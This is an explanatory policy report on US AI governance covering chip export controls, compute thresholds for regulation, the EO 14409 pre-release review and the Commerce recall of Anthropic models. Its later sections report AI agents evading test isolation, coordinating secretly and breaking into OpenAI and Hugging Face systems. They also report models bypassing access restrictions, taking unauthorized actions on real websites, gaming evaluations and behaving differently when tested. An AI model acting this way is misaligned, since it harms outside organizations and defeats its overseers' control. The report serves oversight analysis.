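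The annual defense bill may bring more controls. As of December 3, its backers in Congress still wanted Trump's approval for the stricter chip provisions, The Washington Sun reported. A similar attempt failed in 2025, when congressional leaders left the GAIN AI Act out of the bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. A month later, BIS adopted a weaker version of that idea by requiring companies that export H200s to certify that American supply was sufficient.

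### How much have the controls slowed China?

The controls seem to have had a substantial effect, judging by China's largest data centers. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of them, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

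This is better evidence for the part of the October 2022 rule that restricts the machines and services China needs to make advanced chips. Thresholds for Nvidia's products do not directly limit Huawei's output. But the two kinds of control depend on each other. Huawei's low output would matter much less if Chinese companies could buy unlimited H100s, and those companies would not need Nvidia's chips if Huawei could make enough good ones. The figure also compares single sites, so it leaves out smuggled chips elsewhere in China and rented ones abroad.

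Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, provides more direct evidence. It expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). A company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to exaggerate. But if the estimate is even roughly right, rented chips have been important to Chinese developers, and BIS weakened its controls by taking three years to restrict them.

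The controls have held back China's models much less than its data centers. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind OpenAI's models. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap by training efficiently, distilling American models, and using chips that the controls failed to stop. They are also beginning to use domestic hardware. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Critics argue that the controls created the market for such chips. That is plausible, though China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022.

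One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that the government did not fully understand much of the commercial supply chains and technologies involved, and urged it to consult industry before publishing rules. Earlier consultation might have exposed the weakness that Nvidia exploited with the A800. BIS replied in its 2023 rule that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, and that waiting six months to put the rule into effect would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

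Officials' ignorance explains little of what happened after 2023. BIS put its concern about cloud services in writing three years before it acted, and the president allowed H200 sales because he favored them, not because officials had misread a specification. A more lasting problem is that precise thresholds let chip designers work out exactly what they can build without needing a license. BIS could instead require a license for any chip "useful for training advanced AI", which would be harder to design around. But exporters would then have to guess which products the rule covered, and they already complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule.

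## Does the computing power used in training identify the risky models?

Most American proposals for regulating AI models use a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements when the number of calculations used in training reaches a set level. Export controls instead limit how fast a chip may calculate. Biden's now-revoked order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). California and New York have since written the same figure into law, and both of the main House proposals of 2026 use it. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

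Biden's order also set a far lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on DNA or RNA data, as the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* notes. The order's drafters evidently didn't think a given amount of computing was equally risky in every field.

### How to count the operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer does two things:

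- It predicts the token. This takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter (the learned numbers, mostly weights), or 2 operations per parameter.
- It works backward through the network to find out how to correct the parameters. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 operations per parameter, because the computer has to pass the error back to the previous layer and also calculate each correction.

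That makes 6 operations per parameter per token. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total *C* is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Suppose Heron has 1 trillion parameters and its developer trains it on 16.7 trillion tokens. Training then takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. With 16.6 trillion tokens, the total would be just under 10^26, so the developer could stay below the threshold by dropping less than 1% of the data.

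Suppose someone distills Heron into a student with 30 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes about 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24, operations. That is about 1/56 of the threshold, yet the student may have much of Heron's skill. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about 29 days to train Heron and less than 13 hours to train the student. Both models are invented, and the formula is approximate.

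Estimating training compute from parameters and tokens works reasonably well on real models. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported would have allowed about 10^25 operations at peak speed. The two figures agree if the chips averaged a third of their peak, which is plausible. V3 was among the best open-weight models in the world when it came out, yet its training compute was only about a thirtieth of the American threshold.

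### What the count leaves out

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists four ways developers can get frontier abilities while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use more computing power when the model answers. The list comes from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which mainly aims to repair thresholds rather than abolish them.

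The largest omission is the computing done when people use a model. Generating one token takes only the prediction step, or about 2 operations per parameter. If Heron generated 50 trillion tokens for its customers, it would use another 10^26 operations, and no American law or bill with a compute threshold would count them. Models often do better on hard questions when they can write out thousands of tokens of reasoning first. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. In 2025, systems that reason this way solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

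In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect on one small model. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they made it continue, and its score on a 2024 high-school mathematics contest rose from 50% to 57% without further training. The contest has 30 questions, so the model answered only two more correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 70.3% and 100%, differed by much more, and its training compute was the same in both cases.

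*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing power during use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But the paper also notes that many current techniques plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computing power per answer might waste most of it.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes counting computing beyond the optimal amount per answer as additional training. In its example, using 1,000 times the optimal amount counts as 100 times more training, which would lift a model trained with 10^24 operations to the 10^26 threshold. But customers often choose how long a model reasons, so a developer could not always know before release whether its model would reach the threshold. The paper adds that developers have little reason to avoid the threshold by shifting computing from training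 to answers, because this makes every answer more expensive. That argument holds for a chatbot with millions of users, but it is much less reassuring when a hacker needs only one working attack or a developer uses the model for its own research.

American definitions count the computing power used in post-training, but this helps identify risky models only when post-training uses a lot of it. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised an experimental version of its R1 model from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics contest. This took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of what the underlying model, V3, had needed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also notes that training a model to reason at length can take very little computing power. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5,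 an older and generally weaker model.

Distillation further weakens the link between computing power and skill. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on R1's outputs. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek applied only reinforcement learning to a model of the same size, that model scored 47%. Alibaba had trained the original on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the whole process took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Mathematics contests overstate the skill of distilled models, and the gap with R1 was wider on graduate-level science questions. Bengio and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, but that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

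Even without a teacher model, developers need less compute over time to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on most tests 21 months later, with about a sixth as many training operations. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Meanwhile, developers of frontier models have been doubling their training compute about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

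A fixed threshold therefore becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. If both trends had held for the 37 months since Biden signed his order in October 2023, leading developers would now use about 70 times as much computing power as they did then, and an ability that then took 10^26 operations would take only 4 × 10^24. The threshold would cover more models that are no longer near the frontier and miss efficient ones that would have alarmed the officials who set it. Both trends are uncertain, and efficiency gains measured on ordinary text may not carry over to dangerous skills.

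### Who the laws and bills would cover

Most of the current wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). It covers a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data with general abilities and many possible uses, if training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model and intends to use that much computing power, so coverage can begin before anyone knows what the model can do. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as "large" and have more duties.

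New York's lawmakers originally tried to cover distillation too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) applied to models distilled from frontier models if their final training run cost more than $5 million at average cloud prices. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act omits distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the act now follows California's definition of a covered model. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

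New York's lost clause was a good idea, but it had gaps. Heron's student would need about 1.3 million hours on H100s. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $2.5 million, and the clause would not have covered it. At $4 an hour, the cost would have been right at the limit. The clause also defined distillation as a "supervised" technique for training a "smaller" model. A developer might have avoided it by making the student as large as the teacher, or by having the teacher grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning.

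Two U.S. House of Representatives proposals, the June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keep the 10^26 threshold but classify companies differently.

| Law or bill | Models covered | Developers covered | Developers with more duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Any | Over $500 million in revenue last year |
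| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in computing costs, or a student costing over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | No separate tier |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue last year | Over $500 million in revenue last year |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | Any | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; a top tier starts above $5 billion and at $10 billion |

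A laboratory might spend $3 billion on a model well above the threshold, use it only internally and sell nothing. Under the June draft, the laboratory would not be a frontier developer. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act it would be one, but only in the lowest tier, because both require revenue for the higher tiers. That requirement is hard to defend here, because a company with no customers can still have a dangerous model.

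A computing threshold may also cover companies that only adapt other people's models. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads SB 53 as counting the computing used to train the original model as well as the fine-tuning. On that reading, Airbnb might become a large frontier developer by adapting Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, if Qwen took more than 10^26 operations to train. Airbnb might not be able to find out, since Alibaba has not disclosed the figure. But if California ignores the original training, a company such as Harvey, which makes legal software, could offer near-frontier abilities built on an open-weight model without being covered.

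Curl suggests counting all the computing power but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Airbnb could still fall into the Act's lowest tier, but the higher tiers require at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

Curl says California may have to add the teacher's computing to the student's in cases of distillation. Heron's student would then be over the threshold. A tiny model that a graduate student had fine-tuned on 1,000 of Heron's answers would be too, unless the law also required some minimum amount of training. Developers that train on text from the internet pick up other models' outputs without knowing which ones.

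Legislators knew that SB 53's definition might not last, and wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require more legislation. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and favor simple tests that can be applied early and that outsiders can verify. The department stopped taking public comments on June 1, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and owes its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. It can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition, but legislators removed that power, a California Assembly committee analysis shows.

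Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official would have to review the compute thresholds at least every two years and consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency," but could only raise them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, because they let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The bill's sponsors have therefore allowed for growth in the compute used at the frontier, but not for the decline in the compute needed to match earlier models.

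### The defense of compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the main case for compute thresholds. Training compute correlates with a model's ability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and recommends it only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* agrees and adds that regulators need a way to update the threshold.

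The threshold also spares small companies without requiring them to prove anything. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, once estimated that a 10^26 training run would cost $70 million to $100 million. Cheaper chips have lowered the cost since then, but few startups can spend even a third of his estimate on one model.

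A lower threshold would lose some of this advantage. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a second, for example at 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. The second threshold would probably cover R1 and Heron's student. By Clark's figures, it would also cover models that cost about $1 million to train.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that American and European regulators rely on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical means of checking them. Some companies may not track the exact total. But an enormous training run is hard to conceal, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.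 That seems right for Heron, but a 13-hour run would be much harder to notice.

Defending the threshold as a first filter answers only half of the criticism. Later tests can clear a harmless model with modest effort, but nobody has to run them on a dangerous model that the threshold misses. The defense works best for new dangers. The first model with a given ability will probably come from a developer with a great deal of computing power, since a student model can't be trained until its teacher exists. Officials who examine the teacher get some warning of what its students may soon be able to do, but the threshold is much less effective at catching the students themselves.

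### Three other triggers

Lawmakers could instead cover any model with a **measured capability**, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack. This is closest to what they care about, and EO 14409 already uses a classified hacking benchmark to decide which models to cover. A capability rule would cover a dangerous student model however it was trained. But officials can't measure an ability until the model exists, and by then the developer's staff may already be using it. A law based on capability alone would also either require every small developer to run expensive tests or let each one decide that it didn't need to.

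Developers could game such a trigger by testing the model badly. With a cutoff of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, Astra would be covered in one setup and exempt in the other. A developer could also train a model to fail the chosen questions and restore the skill later. Models may also distort results on their own. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

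**Company revenue or spending** is easier to measure. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Hyperdimensional points out a weakness of compute thresholds, which is that developers try to use less computing power because it is expensive, even when no law encourages them to. A test based on company size partly avoids this problem because few companies try to earn less.

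A laboratory could stay below a revenue threshold by delaying sales while it used its best model internally. Avoiding the threshold by selling through a separate company would be harder, because SB 53 and the House proposals count affiliates' revenue. To get around a spending threshold, a developer might give a cloud company shares in exchange for computing power, and lawyers could then argue about how much the developer had spent. The FRONTIER Act prevents one accounting trick by counting costs whether the company records them as expenses or investments. It also adds up three years of spending, so splitting a large project into many small training runs would not help.

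The third option is to **regulate the developer as a whole**. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. The trigger resembles Michigan's, but the duties would apply to the company's conduct in general instead of to each model above a threshold. Heron's developer would also have to manage the risks from its experiments, its internal deployment and its 30-billion-parameter student. Nobody would need to decide whether the March and June versions of Heron were different models.

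The drawback is that a company might have to apply the same procedures to a harmless translation model as to a hacking agent. A developer could also move its riskiest project into a company it did not legally control, or hire a contractor to do the work. Regulators would then have to examine contracts and ownership, which they know how to do from banking and tax law. This may be easier for them than reconstructing a training run.

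Both company-based triggers and a compute threshold of 10^26 would miss a startup with $20 million in revenue that distilled Heron for a few million dollars. A capability test could catch the model, but only if someone in government knew it existed and had a reason to test it.

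## Do checks before public release come at the right moment?

EO 14409 avoids a compute threshold by selecting models for their hacking skill, but it has officials look at a model only shortly before anyone outside the company can use it. Under the text in the Federal Register, the process has five steps:

1. Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking skill and a threshold score.
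2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that does becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.
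5. The developer releases the model to the public.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The order doesn't set the length of the partners' head start or a standard that a model must meet before release, and it gives officials no power to stop a developer that skips the process. An earlier draft would have asked for models up to 90 days before public release. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that this would slow their releases.

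### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to work out the details, and OpenAI had its next major model ready before they finished. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Thirteen days earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

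OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do, and it agreed to a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, published on June 26, announced the preview but objected to making the process "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from customers and from people defending computer networks. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI released the model the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the preview lasted 13 days.

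The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time but would not publish it. An official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said that did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies reviewed it at the White House.

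Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. It leaves out open-weight models. Reviewers from several offices would examine each model in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.

A developer therefore can't tell from public documents whether its next model is covered. OpenAI can ask the White House, but smaller companies that missed the briefing may not know whom to ask. Some of them fear customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models from the leading labs, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

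Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the information could be out of date within weeks because officials apply the framework to each new model. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the text.

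On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, although the official had called it unclassified in August. The government's only record on the framework's legal basis was a May 24 draft of an executive order on AI security. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

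### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The left-leaning think tank says that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Commerce showed that it could take a company's best models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its model at the government's request and waited for permission to release it.

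Ordinary licensing has published criteria and a way to appeal. The think tank warns that without them, a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened. The 28 withheld messages would help show whether officials have chosen partners fairly.

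Some of the president's usual allies also object. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a policy "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best models departed from the president's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

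The White House replies that companies share only their most advanced cyber models, and do so voluntarily. It says it is not overseeing all new models, and that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told PBS that the order was imperfect but "a step in the right direction", though he worried that it is vague about how models are chosen.

The GPT-5.6 episode gives this view some support. The delay lasted only 13 days and gave the partners time to prepare. OpenAI said it accepted the delay partly to help develop "a repeatable process for future model releases", as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. Congress had not passed a better statute to use instead in June, and it still hasn't.

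Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mostly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president.

For the few companies at the frontier, the process seems to work like a license. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" but went through with it. But the White House could answer much of the criticism by publishing the seven pages. The benchmark and the threshold are classified separately, so publication need not help anyone attack a computer or cheat on the tests. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

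### Harm before release

The process assumes that a model endangers outsiders only once they have access to it. Events at OpenAI contradicted this within two months of the order.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

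The model mainly responsible was an "internal-only research model" about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. EO 14409 gives the government access in the weeks before a planned release, so a model its developer doesn't plan to release would never reach the review. The incident also began about a month before Trump signed the order. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another.

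Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases in October. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In some cases it worked around data access restrictions, and in others it submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact as minimal and the behavior as much less serious than incidents the company had reported that summer. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and many details, partly at the organizations' request.

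A review of new models would also have missed some of these cases because they did not all involve new, highly capable models. Fortune identified the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police as Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had been on sale since October 2025. A benchmark designed to find the world's best hackers is unlikely to have flagged it.

Other tests went wrong in similar ways. Mythos 5 and a research model at Anthropic got into outside systems during pre-release testing, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose such a breach. Its breach followed a contractor's error in setting up the test.

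In Britain, the government was running the tests. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in its July evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions came from a few connected behaviors, not 19 separate incidents. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

American officials could make the same mistake when they review a model under EO 14409. They would be testing the models most capable of hacking, possibly with safeguards off. The framework's high-security environments and access logs are a sensible precaution, if reviewers use them as described. But the Congressional Research Service warned in July that concentrating sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

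Stopping the tests is not a good solution either. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after three of its incidents, and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pauses prevented further accidents while the company improved its controls, but also delayed the evidence needed to decide whether a model was safe to release.

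### The months of internal use

Companies also use unreleased models internally. In April 2026, when only certain customers had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous goals, but it had seen the model take misaligned actions while working, meaning actions that its users or developer did not want.

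A model used inside a developer may have access to the developer's source code or the weights of other models, which a customer's copy never has. It may also help with safety research. Anthropic's list of risks includes a model altering the results of such research, which could make later models look safer than they are. Testing the finished product might not reveal the damage.

Suppose a developer finishes pre-training a model called Heron in January, and its staff start using the model in February. The developer submits Heron to the government in June, gives it to trusted partners in July and sells it to the public in August. Officials would first see Heron four months after staff began using it.

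The order lets a developer ask about a model still "under development", but at the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. They had good reason, because post-training and new safeguards can change a model so much that testing an early version reveals little about the final product. But while a late test is a better guide than an early one to what customers will get, it is a worse guide to what the company's staff are already using, so a single review can't cover both well.

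The framework addresses internal use only by limiting employees' access to a model during the government's 30-day review. In Heron's case, the restriction would begin in June, after four months of internal use, and might end in July. It could also hinder the engineers who have to fix whatever the reviewers find.

California has gone further than the federal government. SB 53 makes large developers plan for catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Officials could learn from the summaries about a powerful model that has no release date, though quarterly reporting wouldn't stop agents in the middle of a break-in.

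Federal oversight should include developers' internal use of their models, especially since the worst known incident involved a model that the public could not use. But there are good reasons not to simply apply the release check earlier. Internal use exposes far fewer people to a model, and a developer's employees are easier to supervise than millions of strangers, some of whom are criminals. If every experimental version needed a government review, research would slow and a small testing office would have more versions than it could examine.

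In response to the break-in, OpenAI promised measures that went beyond its release procedure, including more isolated test environments, tighter control of model weights and more monitoring of what models write as they reason. It also said it would set stricter alignment requirements "throughout a model's lifecycle".

### What the test leaves out

A review before release can also miss dangers in a model that does go on sale, because developers keep updating it. The order does not specify how much a model must change to count as new. If Heron's developer shipped an improved version every six weeks and each one needed a full 30-day review, officials would be reviewing some version of Heron on 30 of every 42 days. Customers would get each improvement, including security fixes, a month late. If only the first version needed a review, the June results could soon describe a version that nobody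 used any more.

A middle course would be to review an update only when the developer's own tests show a large gain in hacking skill. That would rely on the developer to run those tests and report the results honestly, and small gains could add up without any single update triggering a review.

The benchmark also measures only cyber skill. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold. Anthropic evidently considers biology a serious risk too. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it added protections that blocked some high-risk cyber and biology requests and sent them to an older model, Axios reported.

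Starting with hacking was reasonable, because the NSA understands it and Mythos had just made it urgent. Models that are more capable overall also tend to score higher in many fields, so the hacking benchmark would probably pick out most models that are dangerous in other ways. But reviewers who then spend their 30 days on cyberattacks may learn nothing about a model's knowledge of viruses. The framework's reference to "national security risks" might let them look more widely, though outsiders can't tell without seeing the text.

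A benchmark of skill also doesn't show what a model will do when nobody has asked it to attack anything. OpenAI knew that the models it was testing could hack, since it was evaluating their hacking skill, but it had not foreseen that they would coordinate and attack a real company. To find this kind of behavior, testers have to watch many agents work for long periods, and the agents may behave differently when there are signs of a test. Protect Democracy points out that independent researchers can't know whether the government's framework tests for the failure that led to the break-in.

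Finally, the software around a model can change after the review. A filter that blocks requests to write an attack doesn't remove the model's ability to write one, so users regain access to that ability if the developer loosens the filter. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's protections would block some legitimate security work. A company in that position will probably want to relax its filters as customers complain, and may do so long after the government's review ends.

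New tools have the opposite effect, letting a model that looked safe do more. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol with an "ultra" mode that lets it work harder on a task and delegate parts of it. If a developer added such a mode a month after release, a test of the original product would understate what customers could do with the model. Reviewers can partly allow for this by testing a model with its safeguards off and with the best tools available. The result is closer to a worst case, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards work and can't account for tools that don't exist yet.

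### What a check before release catches

A check before release works best against misuse by outsiders. Outside testers may find a request that gets past the filters, and the developer can fix the gap before criminals start looking for it. OpenAI says it spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards before the GPT-5.6 preview, but its staff may share assumptions that the NSA's specialists do not.

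Intervening before release is also less disruptive than intervening later, because no business depends on the model yet. A delay costs the developer some revenue and makes customers wait a few weeks. If officials discover a problem after release, they have to interrupt products and work that rely on the model, as they did with Fable 5.

The largest benefit may be the time defenders gain. A bank or software company with early access to a model that finds security flaws can repair its own systems before attackers have a similar tool. The advantage is temporary. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including the open ones that the framework leaves out, to be about as good at hacking soon. But if the people who can fix the most serious flaws hear about them, a few weeks can be enough.

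GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse the order called for, is supposed to get that information to them. The White House launched it on July 14 and said the clearinghouse had already begun sorting reports of flaws by urgency. Companies that share such reports want protection from lawsuits. A 2015 law provides it, but Congress keeps renewing that law for short periods. The protection lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. When Protect Democracy sued, the protection was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, and the Senate had voted to extend it only until December 11. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

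## What happened when export law was applied to a running AI model?

EO 14409 gave officials no way to stop a developer that declined to cooperate. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department turned to export law instead. It barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. Customers were already using both models, and Anthropic could not tell which of them were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the models from everyone for 19 days.

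### From release to recall and back

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On June 10 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models.

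Amazon researchers had meanwhile reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a call may have prompted the evaluation. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

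The two sides also differ on what happened before the order. An official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions no such request. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence. An informal, unwritten request would be consistent with both accounts.

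The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to threaten Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic disabled both models within hours, apologized to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

Freifeld of Reuters reported that senior technical staff from Anthropic were due to meet Commerce officials on June 15. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions about it. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that Trump said on June 19 that he did not see the company as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly".

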